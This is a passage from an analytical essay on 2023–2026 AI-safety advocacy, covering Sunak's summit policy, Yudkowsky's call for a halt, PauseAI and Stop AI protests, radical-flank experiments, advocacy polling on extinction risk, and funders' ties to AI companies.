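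Sunak's ambitions explain the timing better than either of these explanations. He wanted Britain to become the "geographical home of global AI safety regulation", a phrase that LBC's *Global representatives gather for Rishi Sunak’s AI safety summit* quotes. If he had kept to April's plan for a British rival to ChatGPT, the same shortage of experts would have led Hogarth to look for people who build models rather than people who test them for catastrophic risks. Britain could also become a leader in safety with £100 million, which Sunak boasted in October was more than any other country had spent on it.

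Sunak (2023) made that boast in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, where he also quoted the extinction statement in full. He attributed it to "hundreds of the world's leading AI experts" and did not mention the center. He then said that people need not lose sleep over the risk and that some experts thought it would never materialize. He justified acting anyway by saying that "so many of the biggest developers" were giving the warning themselves. The executives' signatures seem to have impressed him most, although critics saw them as the statement's main weakness. They did not persuade him to restrict the companies, however, and he said Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate".

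### What lasted

Sunak used the same speech to announce an AI Safety Institute, which took over the taskforce's work. The next government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Sunak also proposed an international panel of experts to report on the state of AI, modeled on the one that assesses climate science. The proposal became the International AI Safety Report, chaired by Bengio. The Future of Life Institute was on the guest list again for the next summit, according to the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

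Sunak later became a paid, part-time senior adviser to Anthropic, one of the companies he had met in May 2023. Former ministers had to consult the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA) before taking such jobs, and ACOBA's *Business appointment application* (2025) sets out the terms for his role. For two years after leaving office, he could not lobby the British government for the company, approach it on the company's behalf or advise on bids for government contracts. He had to limit himself to strategy, economics and geopolitics. He left office in July 2024, so these restrictions have since expired, but a ban on using privileged information has no end date. Sunak said he would give his pay to a charity he and his wife had founded.

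The committee did not think the job could reasonably be seen as a reward. Sunak had never met Anthropic alone, and the Cabinet Office knew of no decision he had made specific to the company. Still, the committee noted that some of his policies could be seen as benefiting a company like Anthropic.

Clifford followed him in September 2026, becoming Anthropic's managing director of international affairs, responsible for its dealings with governments outside North America (Stan, 2026, *Matt Clifford quits ARIA*). He planned to remain chair of ARIA, which officials had agreed to in August on condition that he stay out of decisions that might benefit Anthropic. Chi Onwurah, chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, told the government in the committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) that holding both jobs was "a clear conflict of interest". Two days later, Clifford decided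 to resign from ARIA. The science minister, McDonald, let him stay until 6 November for a handover and barred ARIA from agreeing any partnership with Anthropic in the meantime (McDonald, 2026).

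## The shutdown call, the street protests and their effect on moderate groups

While some advocates were taking positions inside the British and American governments, others thought quiet advice would never be enough. On 29 March 2023, as the pause letter was making news, TIME magazine published an article by Eliezer Yudkowsky that went much further than the letter's proposed six-month halt. Eight weeks later, a new group called PauseAI held its first protest outside a Microsoft office in Brussels. Campaigners have argued ever since about whether such people make the better-connected organizations seem more reasonable or discredit them by association.

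### A permanent halt, enforced by airstrike

Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California and had been warning about superhuman machines for about twenty years. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough*, Yudkowsky (2023) wrote that he respected everyone who had signed the pause letter and that a six-month pause was better than nothing. He had not signed because he thought the letter understated the danger and was "asking for too little".

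An EA Forum thread, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, reproduces most of Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument. Getting from the first idea of AI to the systems of 2023 had taken more than 60 years, and he thought making a superhuman system safe could take at least half as long. He argued that people could not learn from failure as engineers normally do, because the first failure would kill everyone.

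Yudkowsky wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. Under his proposal, governments would shut down the big computing clusters, track every specialized chip sold, and cap the computing power anyone could use for training, lowering the cap as algorithms improved. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, he wrote, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also thought nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs. Of the warnings published that spring, his was the closest to a classic securitizing move, because it named both a threat to survival and the emergency measures he wanted.

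Forum members disagreed about how extreme the plan was. One pointed out that Israel had bombed nuclear sites in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 without starting a war, and another replied that neither country had nuclear weapons. A third thought the plan made sense for someone who, like Yudkowsky, considered catastrophe almost certain, but was "absolutely insane" for anyone who put the chance below 20 percent.

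A reporter raised the article at a White House briefing the next day, citing its prediction of human extinction rather than the airstrikes. The White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023) records two questions from Peter Doocy of Fox News. He first asked whether the government would regulate AI, as a thousand of "the world's smartest people" wanted, and Jean-Pierre described the administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in response. Doocy then quoted a MIRI expert's prediction that without an indefinite pause "literally everyone on Earth will die", and asked if she agreed that this did not sound good. Jean-Pierre and the room laughed, and she ended by thanking him "for the drama".

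The exchange does not prove that Yudkowsky made the institute look sensible, because Jean-Pierre gave her serious answer before Doocy mentioned him, and Doocy delivered the question about him as a joke. Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* covered Yudkowsky's demand alongside the pause letter, while Asher (2023) covered the exchange in the Independent under a headline about the press secretary's laughter.

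### PauseAI's first protests and its money

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutchman who became worried about AI after hearing a talk by Nick Bostrom, put his job on hold and founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023, according to PauseAI's *About Us*. PauseAI (2023) announced its first protest for lunchtime on 23 May outside Microsoft's Innovation Center in Brussels. It chose Microsoft because the company had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. The protesters wanted governments, especially the European Union, to hold a summit on the risks of AI and pause development until people were prepared for it.

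Rishi Sunak met the heads of three AI companies the following day, and within a month his government was preparing a summit. The protesters had got half of what they asked for, but there is no sign that Sunak had noticed them. They demonstrated outside Bletchley Park during the summit in November. In the United States, Holly Elmore, an evolutionary biologist, organized one protest before the summit and another against Meta's release of its language models for anyone to download (The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*). The crowds were often very small. Elmore said this was because people who truly understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting" (Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*).

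PauseAI took its name from the pause letter, and the Future of Life Institute has since become its largest single funder, according to Goldman's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026). The Future of Life Institute's *PauseAI US* (2026) lists another $200,000 for Elmore's separate group. These grants are poor evidence that the institute was behind the 2023 protests, because it is unclear when its support began, though they could fairly be cited as a sign of a coordinated campaign. The sums are also modest. By mid-2026 PauseAI had run for three years on less than $600,000, about a seventh of what Open Philanthropy gave the Center for AI Safety in April 2023 alone.

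### The radical flank effect

Sociologists call the influence of a movement's radicals on its moderates the radical flank effect. Herbert Haines introduced the idea in a 1984 study of the American civil rights movement. He found that outside donors gave more to moderate organizations as Black radicals became more prominent. His *Radical Flank Effects* says that radicals can harm moderates as well as help them. It also defines "radical" by how far outsiders accept a group's aims, language and methods as legitimate, so the same group may be radical to one audience and moderate to another.

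It is hard to tell cause from effect in historical cases, because radicals may become more extreme when moderates are already succeeding. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) avoided this problem with two online experiments on a total of 2,772 people. The researchers randomly assigned participants to read about an activist group with a moderate or radical agenda and moderate or radical tactics. All participants then read the same description of a moderate group and rated their support for it.

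The first experiment was about animal rights. The radical agenda was to end all human use of animal products, and the radical tactics were blocking traffic and dousing delivery trucks with blood and entrails. The second experiment was about climate change. The radical agenda was to abolish fossil fuels within a year, and the radical tactics were damaging company property and throwing stones at employees' cars. The moderate tactics in both experiments were peaceful marches and teach-ins.

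| What participants read about first | Support for the moderate animal rights group | Support for the moderate climate group |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate agenda, moderate tactics | 4.90 | 68.4 |
| Moderate agenda, radical tactics | 5.32 | 73.5 |
| Radical agenda, moderate tactics | 5.12 | 70.2 |
| Radical agenda, radical tactics | 5.17 | 72.8 |

Averaged over both agendas, radical tactics raised support for the moderates from 5.01 to 5.25 in the first experiment and from 69.3 to 73.2 in the second. Each rise is about 0.14 standard deviations. With an effect that size, a randomly chosen person who read about radical tactics would support the moderates more strongly than a randomly chosen person who did not about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if the tactics had no effect. A radical agenda had no significant effect on support for the moderates in either experiment.

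The likely reason is that a group that lobbies and marches seems less extreme next to people who throw stones, and participants identified with it more. The radical groups themselves lost support. In the animal rights experiment, support for the first group fell from 3.94 to 2.99 if it used radical tactics, and from 4.46 to 2.53 if it had a radical agenda.

Simpson and colleagues warn that their design may favor contrast, because participants encountered the two groups within minutes of each other. With more time in between, people might blur them together. The experiments also didn't include an opponent telling participants that the two groups were the same. Later results are mixed. For *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues ran two more experiments, on a university's catering and on fracking, and found no consistent benefit. *They're going too far*, an experiment on 1,407 Austrians,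 suggests that moderates gain by openly distancing themselves from radicals. Willer and Feinberg also helped run six experiments, described by Stanford Graduate School of Business, in which extreme protest made people identify less with the cause itself.

### Whether Yudkowsky and PauseAI helped the moderates

Yudkowsky had a radical agenda, but his tactic was to write a magazine article, so he belongs in the third row of the table, where the moderates gained little or nothing. His call for airstrikes doesn't make his tactics radical, because he was asking governments to carry them out under a treaty, whereas the activists in the experiments did the damage themselves. PauseAI marched peacefully under a code of conduct, so it belongs in the third row or the first, depending on whether a reader finds a pause radical. If the experiments are a good guide, neither Yudkowsky nor PauseAI did much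 for the institute or the center in 2023.

The experiments do not rule out a slower effect. In a funding appeal on the site Manifund, Elmore argued that animal charities could negotiate larger cages with food companies only because groups like PETA publicly made the strongest version of the case. Without such pressure, she thought, AI safety groups were "at the mercy of industry". This is plausible, but a survey lasting a few minutes cannot measure what politicians and companies will consider over several years.

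Direct evidence about AI is very limited. One forum member showed the TIME article to four friends outside the field. One was persuaded that AI development should slow drastically, and another wanted safeguards but found the article overwrought. Four people are too few to support a conclusion, and she did not ask what they thought of the pause letter. A proper test would show the article to a random half of a large sample before asking everyone about the institute. No such experiment seems to have been published.

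Haines's original measure, money, doesn't show the article's effect either. The center's income rose sharply in 2023, but Open Philanthropy had begun funding it before the article appeared, and ChatGPT had made the subject more attractive to donors.

After the shutdown call, officials described the two organizations more respectfully and newspapers described them more suspiciously. Eight weeks after the laughter in Washington, the British prime minister's office acknowledged an existential risk from AI, and by October Sunak was quoting the extinction statement. By early 2024 Politico was calling the center and its allies "AI doomsayers funded by billionaires". The comparison is weak, because few reporters had written about the center before May 2023, and because GPT-4 and Geoffrey Hinton's resignation came in the same few months. Still, officials would probably not have taken up the subject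 so soon if Yudkowsky had turned all of it into a joke. The journalists who attacked the organizations wrote mainly about their donors, not about his remarks on airstrikes.

The rival hypothesis is that radicals make every warning look cultish. A forum member feared in March 2023 that the article would "just alienate people" and make the field lose credibility with those who liked AI but wanted it to be safe. The policy writer Anton Leicht argued similarly in September 2025 that a popular movement "exposes reasonable AI safety organisations to association with perceived crackpot protesters", as quoted in Transformer. Such damage could have occurred without leaving much evidence, since officials who dismiss a subject as fringe don't usually say so publicly. It seems least likely to have affected scientists like Hinton, whose reputations did not depend on the movement, and most likely to have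 affected small organizations that the public knew only by their message.

### Why established funders stayed away from protest

Open Philanthropy did not fund the campaign for a pause. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on its AI grants, gives a reason in a forum post (lukeprog, in *lukeprog's quick takes*). He thought most concrete progress, such as government AI safety institutes and chip export controls, came from dozens of people working behind the scenes for years and not from "splashy public communications". He added that public argument might be necessary but was far from sufficient.

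Elmore offers a harsher explanation in *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, where she alleges that Open Philanthropy gave her "nonsensical reasons" in 2023 because it served the interests of Anthropic. She is inferring a motive, and the foundation's worry about harmful regulation is older than the company. Her complaint about effective altruists in general is stronger. She says they would not come to her protests and then cited the low turnout as a reason to dismiss a pause. Others objected that slogans lack nuance. She answered in her Manifund appeal that environmentalism draws its political power from non-experts who grasp the main issues, and that she could trust such people with the message "pause until it's safe".

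The funders' reluctance to pay for street protests is evidence against the simplest charge of orchestration, that donors set out to frighten the public, because such donors would have funded the protests. It is consistent with the version in which donors prefer to reach officials privately, which is roughly the strategy Muehlhauser was defending.

That strategy had produced results, including President Biden's executive order and Britain's AI Safety Institute. But President Trump rescinded the order, and by late 2025 the European Union was preparing to weaken and delay its AI Act, so the protesters could reply that gains made without public support do not last.

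### Hunger strikes, a lockdown and a firebombing

In 2025 Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book-length version of the argument. That year a few activists in the Bay Area, Britain and India went on hunger strike to protest against companies rather than governments. Michael Trazzi fasted for a week outside Google DeepMind's London offices. He told Transformer that a one-day protest puts no pressure on a company, and that pressure requires "coming every day" and "actually being annoying". PauseAI kept to lawful marches. In February 2026 about 300 people marched from OpenAI's London offices to those of DeepMind and Meta, the largest AI safety protest until then.

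Stop AI, which Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded in 2024, went further. They had left PauseAI after arguing there for breaking the law nonviolently. "I kicked them out," Elmore told Goldman. Reichstadter was one of the hunger strikers, outside Anthropic, and police later jailed him for allegedly defying a court order to stay away from OpenAI. In November 2025, a member of Stop AI's legal defense team served Sam Altman with a subpoena on stage in a San Francisco theater. The same month, OpenAI told its staff to shelter in place after callers warned police that Kirchner was threatening to murder people at its offices. He had allegedly assaulted another Stop AI leader in a dispute over nonviolence, and he was still missing the following April.

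On 10 April 2026 a 20-year-old man allegedly tried to firebomb Altman's home and then threatened to burn down OpenAI's headquarters. He had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over two years, including "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." PauseAI said none of the messages explicitly called for violence and that he had never been a member. He had also asked on Stop AI's forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and he stopped posting there after being told it would. Both groups condemned the attack.

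Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a longtime critic of the movement, told Goldman that people who keep insisting extinction is imminent can radicalize "young, anxious followers" without advocating violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against confusing campaigners for regulation with people who want to destroy technology by force, and thought that ignoring peaceful groups could itself feed resentment. Weiss-Blatt's concern is reasonable, although one suspect's case doesn't show how often such rhetoric leads to violence, and people who sincerely believe everyone may die will find it hard to say so calmly.

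The attack was closer than anything in 2023 to the radical tactics that helped moderates in the experiments. But participants in those experiments had no reason to connect the two groups they read about, whereas reporters in 2026 found the suspect's messages on PauseAI's server. Elmore, who was on her way to lobby Congress when the news broke, complained of being "really smeared" by the connection. The Future of Life Institute published its grant to her group a month later, so it evidently did not consider the connection too damaging.

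## Polls commissioned by advocates and public acceptance of the warning

Protests about AI drew small crowds in 2023, but advocates could cite polls in which most Americans seemed to share their fears. The Center for AI Safety wrote in its press release that the extinction statement affirmed "growing public sentiment", since 61 percent of Americans believed AI threatened humanity's future. Four months later, Jaan Tallinn said in the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023) that surveys had confirmed that the public was "very, very concerned". Securitization theorists count citizens among the audiences for such warnings, so these claims bear on whether the 2023 warnings succeeded.

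### Who asked what in 2023

Reuters and the polling company Ipsos published the 61 percent figure two weeks before the extinction statement. The headline of Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, say 61% of Americans* (2023) is stronger than the text, which says that these respondents thought AI *could* threaten civilization. The center repeated the headline's version. According to The Hill's *6 in 10 view AI as threat to humanity’s future*, about 22 percent disagreed and 17 percent were not sure.

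The center was probably right that the sentiment was growing, though a single poll cannot show this. AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a list updated until January 2024, includes a Monmouth University phone poll from January 2023 in which 55 percent of respondents worried about AI as an existential threat. In an older poll on the list with very similar questions, 44 percent did.

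The AI Policy Institute, which Daniel Colson co-founded, is the clearest case of an advocacy group commissioning polls. It announced in *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI* that it would "both gauge and shape public opinion" and "pressure lawmakers to take action". It hired the commercial pollster YouGov to survey voters in July 2023 and released more of the results in *Poll shows voters want rules on deep fakes*.

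Rethink Priorities, a think tank, paid for its own surveys and posted them on the EA Forum. AI Impacts warns that Rethink Priorities "may have an agenda". YouGov also ran its own polls on AI. Six days after the pause letter became public, it asked 20,810 adults about a pause (YouGov, 2023) and about the end of the human race (YouGov, 2023). It put the extinction statement to a smaller sample in *Views on AI* (2023).

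| Sponsor and pollster | Date and sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | 3 April, 20,810 adults | Six-month pause, after a sentence on the letter and its signatories' fears | 69% support, 13% oppose |
| YouGov | 3 April, 20,810 adults | How concerned people were that AI might wipe out humanity | 46% concerned, 40% not |
| Rethink Priorities | April, 2,444 adults | Pause on some AI research, after arguments from both sides | 51% support, 25% oppose |
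| Reuters and Ipsos | May, 4,415 people | Whether AI's effects could be "so harmful that it would risk humankind's future" | 61% agree, 22% disagree |
| YouGov | 1–5 June, 2,000 adult citizens | The extinction statement, word for word | 55% agree, 18% disagree |
| YouGov | 1–5 June, 2,000 adult citizens | Six-month pause on "some kinds of AI development", with no preamble | 56% support, 20% oppose |
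| Rethink Priorities | 2–3 June, 2,407 adults | The extinction statement, word for word | 59% agree, 26% disagree |
| AI Policy Institute, with YouGov | 18–21 July, 1,001 voters | The extinction statement | 70% agree, 11% disagree |
| AI Policy Institute, with YouGov | 18–21 July, 1,001 voters | "A legally enforced pause on advanced artificial intelligence research" | 49% support, 25% oppose |

The best evidence for what Tallinn said is that more people agreed than disagreed in every row, including the rows for polls that no advocate paid for.

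The AI Policy Institute's summaries were less reliable than its data. It announced that 76 percent of voters "believe" AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. According to AI Impacts' list, YouGov had asked how concerned voters were about such a threat, and the 76 percent includes 33 percent who were only "somewhat" concerned. People can be somewhat concerned about a threat they think very unlikely. The institute also reported that voters preferred slowing AI down to speeding it up by 72 percent to 8. AI Impacts lists two separate questions, with results of 72 to 12 and 82 to 8, so the institute seems to have taken one number from each. The error is small, but Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) repeated it, and the Future of Life Institute linked to the Axios article as evidence of public concern.

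### How wording moves the answers

GovAI's *What does the public think about AI* warns that results in this field depend heavily on how pollsters frame a question, whom they ask and when. One reason is agreement bias, the tendency of people with no firm view to agree with whatever statement a pollster shows them, because agreeing is polite and takes little thought. In the AI Policy Institute's July poll, 62 percent agreed that it would be good if AI progress "was stopped or significantly slowed". Four months earlier, when the polling firm Public First offered a choice of three speeds, only 33 percent wanted AI development to slow, while 39 percent wanted about the same pace and 11 percent wanted it faster. The pause letter came out between the two polls and may account for some of the difference. But even later in the year, when people could also call the pace about right, 49 percent thought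 AI was developing too fast, according to *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*.

Pollsters can also inflate a majority by leaving out "don't know" as an answer. In September 2023 the AI Policy Institute's *Poll Shows Voters Oppose Open Sourcing AI Models* reported that 71 percent of voters thought the risks of AI greater than its benefits and wanted to err on the side of caution, while 29 percent took the opposite side. Those figures add up to 100, so the poll recorded no undecided voters. If a quarter of the voters had been unsure and the rest had split the same way, only 53 percent would have favored caution. The AI Policy Institute (2025) did better in a poll on cybersecurity rules, which gave the case for and against them and offered "not sure" as an answer. Although 21 percent chose it, voters still supported the rules by 64 percent to 15.

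There is less evidence than one might expect that one-sided preambles, the flaw critics mention most, inflate support in these polls. In its first pause question, YouGov told people that more than 1,000 technology leaders feared "profound risks to society and humanity", and gave no opposing view. After complaints, YouGov randomly assigned 1,000 people to three versions. Support was 57 percent with no preamble, 61 percent with the original one and 60 percent with a version that added the critics' arguments. Each group had only about 330 people, so a gap of less than 7 points between two of them could easily be due to chance. The preamble may have added a few points, but a majority supported a pause without it. The original wording had drawn 69 percent support a week earlier, so the date or the sample changed the result more than the preamble did.

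The experiment also gives a rough measure of how much a list of signatories sways public opinion. Mentioning a thousand technology leaders and their fears raised support for a pause by at most 4 points in this sample, and possibly not at all. The signatures probably mattered more to reporters and ministers than to the public.

Rethink Priorities found lower support, 51 percent, when it said only that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter and that others disagreed. It also let people give a neutral answer, which 20 percent did, so the balanced wording may not fully explain the difference.

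Advocates on other sides of the AI debate commission polls too. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), published by ITIF, a technology think tank in Washington, accuses the firm Blue Rose Research of using leading questions and false choices about AI and jobs to find messages that would help Democratic candidates. But ITIF adds that this does not mean the public's anxieties about AI "are manufactured", and the same seems true of the anxieties reported in the 2023 polls.

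### Concern and priority

The widest gap is between what people say when a pollster raises AI and what they bring up themselves. AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023) cites Gallup's regular question about the country's most important problem, in which less than 1 percent of Americans named AI. In Rethink Priorities' June survey, 59 percent agreed with the extinction statement, but 68 percent said that in their daily lives they worried only a little or not at all about AI's negative effects.

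People also ranked AI below several other dangers, a sobering result for the advocates. In an April survey published on the EA Forum, Rethink Priorities asked people to choose the most likely cause of human extinction from a list. Nuclear war was chosen by 42 percent and AI by 4 percent. YouGov asked about nine possible causes that month, and AI ranked fifth by level of concern, behind nuclear weapons, world war, pandemics and climate change. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that many people who rejected the extinction statement said other threats were more pressing. Another 23 percent did not believe that AI would cause extinction.

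Naming a danger makes people more worried about it. In its second April poll, YouGov asked about human extinction in general before naming any cause, and 43 percent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned. Later in the poll, 46 percent of the same respondents were concerned about extinction from AI and 66 percent about extinction from nuclear weapons. These answers are inconsistent in the same way as the AI researchers' estimates of risk.

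Numerical estimates are even less reliable. Rethink Priorities asked for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median answer was 15 percent. Public First had offered six options for a similar question, and the median was 1 percent. AI Impacts concludes that people's real estimates, if they have any, must be well below 15 percent, because people consider several other risks larger. An advocate who quoted the 15 percent figure as the public's considered judgment would be misleading people, even though the pollsters reported it correctly.

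### The same sentence in a sponsored and an independent poll

YouGov asked the public about the extinction statement twice within seven weeks, once for itself and once for the AI Policy Institute, so the two results are fairly comparable. Agreement was 55 percent in YouGov's own poll and 70 percent in the commissioned one, a gap of 15 points. The polls' margins of error were 2.6 and 3.3 points, which gives a margin of about 4.2 points for the difference (the square root of 2.6² + 3.3²), so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

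Some of the 15-point gap arises because fewer people took no side in the AI Policy Institute's poll (19 percent) than in YouGov's (27 percent). Among those who did take a side, agreement was 86 percent in the AI Policy Institute's poll (70 out of 81) and 75 percent in YouGov's (55 out of 73). If 27 percent of the AI Policy Institute's sample had taken no side and the rest had split in the same proportions, about 63 percent would have agreed. So roughly 7 of the 15 points come from the smaller share who took no side, and the other 8 come from higher agreement among those who did.

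The sponsor may not have influenced either part. The AI Policy Institute surveyed voters, who probably have more opinions than adult citizens in general, after seven more weeks of news about AI. But its questionnaire also asked about hacking, catastrophic accidents and whether AI would make people dumber. If those questions came first, they could have made voters anxious.

Rethink Priorities' result suggests that a sponsor's sympathies do not always show in its poll results. Its 59 percent was close to YouGov's 55, and among people who took a side, its figure was 69 percent, lower than YouGov's. A reasonable estimate for June 2023 is that between 55 and 60 percent of Americans agreed with the sentence.

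### Pollsters without a stake, and the years since

Some of the rise in concern came before the 2023 statements or had other causes. The Pew Research Center regularly asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned or more excited. According to AI Impacts' list, the share who were more concerned was 37 percent in 2021, 38 percent in 2022 and 52 percent by August 2023. The last increase followed ChatGPT's release as well as both statements, and Pew's question doesn't mention extinction. In a Quinnipiac University poll published about a week before the extinction statement, 54 percent of respondents thought AI posed a danger to humanity and 31 percent thought it would benefit humanity.

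YouGov's question about the end of the human race is a better test of the campaign because YouGov repeated it. In April, 46 percent of respondents were concerned. YouGov (2023) found that 43 percent of 1,989 adults were concerned in November, after the extinction statement, Geoffrey Hinton's resignation and the Bletchley summit. Rethink Priorities likewise found almost no change in everyday worry about AI between April and early June. The organizations got the subject onto front pages and into a prime minister's speech, but they don't seem to have made the public more afraid of extinction.

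YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that by August 2025, 44 percent of respondents thought AI had had a negative effect on American society and 24 percent a positive one, compared with 35 and 29 percent on a similar question in June 2023. Only 16 percent put AI among the three most likely causes of human extinction, compared with 55 percent for nuclear war. Americans seem to have grown more negative about AI mainly for other reasons. For instance, 62 percent expected it to destroy more jobs than it created. Americans' views also depend on how AI is used. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University (2026) found them almost evenly divided on whether AI would do more harm or good in health care.

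The Future of Life Institute had a particular reason to keep polling, because its 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence made strong public support one of the conditions for lifting the ban. Its survey report from the same month found that half of Americans thought it very likely that advanced AI would seriously harm humanity "if developed without proper safeguards" (Future of Life Institute, 2025). That qualification makes agreement easy, since few people would defend building anything dangerous without proper safeguards. The report also counted a majority as "not bought in" to expert-level AI by combining people who never wanted it with people who would accept it once somebody had confirmed it was safe. Many AI executives would say they belonged to the second group. To its credit, the institute reported that majorities also found AI's benefits a good reason to develop it.

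The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) has the same weakness. In June 2026, 86 percent of 1,007 likely voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, but an off switch sounds as if it has no drawbacks. Asking what people would give up for one, such as cheaper services or a lead over China, would be more informative. The group did check whether voters' preferences stayed the same when the wording changed.

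### Extinction headlines and present harms

Critics of the extinction statement had argued that it would distract people from the harm AI was already doing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants. They published their plan before collecting the data, so they could not choose a convenient analysis afterward. They randomly assigned people to read news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harm to society or its benefits, and then asked how concerned they were about various risks.

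People who read the catastrophic headlines became more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. In every group, present harms worried people much more than extinction did. Fabrizio Gilardi concluded in a University of Zurich press release (2025) that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or.'" Neither he nor his fellow researcher Emma Hoes had any obvious sympathy for the extinction warning. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* quotes Hoes calling it "sci-fi doom" when she announced the result, and criticizes the phrase but welcomes the finding.

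This is good evidence against the claim that extinction headlines make readers forget present harms. It is much weaker evidence about ministers, who have limited staff, and editors, who have limited space. A minister could worry about both dangers but hold a summit on only one.

### Whether knowing the funder would change minds

YouGov's June question quoted the extinction statement without saying who had written it, signed it or funded the organization behind it, details that matter to the charge of orchestration. The answers therefore cannot show whether people who agreed with the statement trusted the Center for AI Safety.

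A researcher could test this cheaply by telling a random half of a sample who funded the center before asking about its statement. No one seems to have published such an experiment on AI warnings, so it is untested whether disclosure would have destroyed public trust or made no difference. The nearest evidence is anecdotal. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, some researchers suspected that AI Impacts' questions to AI experts reflected the views of its funders in effective altruism. These researchers knew the field and were probably already suspicious, so their reaction is a poor guide to how an ordinary voter would respond.

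### Agreement without urgency

By Ole Wæver's definition, the audience for the 2023 warnings included voters, at least indirectly. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a paper on how to mobilize the public about AI, argues that policymakers respond to public demand, at least in critical constituencies. Majorities agreed with the extinction statement in all three polls that quoted it, so the public accepted the warning, judging only by the statement's wording.

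Under the theory, people who accept that something threatens their survival should also tolerate measures they would normally reject and treat the threat as more urgent than ordinary business. The closest thing to an exceptional measure in the 2023 polls was the legally enforced pause, which had more supporters than opponents but not quite a majority. In Public First's poll, taken before the pause letter, 24 percent called a ban on new AI research a good idea and 48 percent a bad one. Rethink Priorities itself warned that people who agreed with the extinction statement might not support policies that gave AI the same priority as pandemics or nuclear weapons. Many people also had little to lose from a pause, since 42 percent of YouGov's June sample had never used an AI tool.

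So the polls show a public that would have let governments act on AI but was not insisting on it, which falls short of full audience acceptance. The AI Policy Institute came close to admitting this when it wrote that AI was "less salient as a political issue than other topics". A senator who knew that 55 percent agreed with the extinction statement, but that fewer than 1 percent considered AI the country's main problem, could either vote for safety testing or ignore the subject without fear of the voters.

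## Whether the organizations served the AI companies

In September 2026, reporters were still asking what AI executives had to gain from warning people about their own products (ABC News, *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*, 2026). If the 2023 statements served those companies, the advocates' funders should have had a stake in the companies, and the advocates should have gone easy on them afterward. The first prediction is partly true, but later evidence mostly contradicts the second.

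### The donors' ties to OpenAI and Anthropic

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit. Open Philanthropy (2017) explained that the grant's main aim was to gain influence over the laboratory. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and oversee safety and governance with one other director. The staff thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have "far more influence over how things play out" than groups working only on reducing risk. They also hoped that a close tie to a leading laboratory would make work on AI risk more respectable and help shape policy discussions.

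The same page disclosed that Dario Amodei, then a researcher at OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. In 2021 the Amodeis and five colleagues left OpenAI to found Anthropic. Karnofsky, by then married to Daniela, later joined the company.

Dustin Moskovitz had business ties to both OpenAI and Anthropic. According to *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Sam Altman led a $50 million investment in Moskovitz's software company, Asana, in 2016, and Asana and OpenAI shared a board member. Moskovitz joined a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. In 2023, Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy held one of the four seats on Anthropic's board, though the foundation said he had no financial interest in the company. Jason Matheny of RAND became one of five trustees of a body that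 helps choose Anthropic's directors, and stepped down within months to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work.

The Future of Life Institute also had a tie to Anthropic, which critics mentioned less often. Jaan Tallinn, its co-founder and board member, led the 2021 investment in Anthropic that Moskovitz joined. He later signed a letter asking Anthropic and others to stop training their most powerful models.

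Moskovitz told Politico in October 2023 that any returns from Anthropic would be "entirely redirected back into our philanthropic work". In early 2025, he and Cari Tuna moved the shares into a nonprofit. Fortune's *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (2025) valued the stake at $500 million. The stake would have been worth billions by the time Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, according to a New York Times article excerpted in Jacobine's *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (2026). The couple's spokesman would not name the nonprofit.

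The pledge answers the accusation that Moskovitz wanted to get richer, but it does not remove the conflict of interest. A rule that raised Anthropic's value would give his causes more to spend, and a foundation can want money for its causes as much as an investor wants it for himself. Outsiders also cannot check who controls the shares, because the nonprofit is unnamed. When the two statements came out in 2023, Moskovitz still owned the stake and had not yet made the pledge to Politico.

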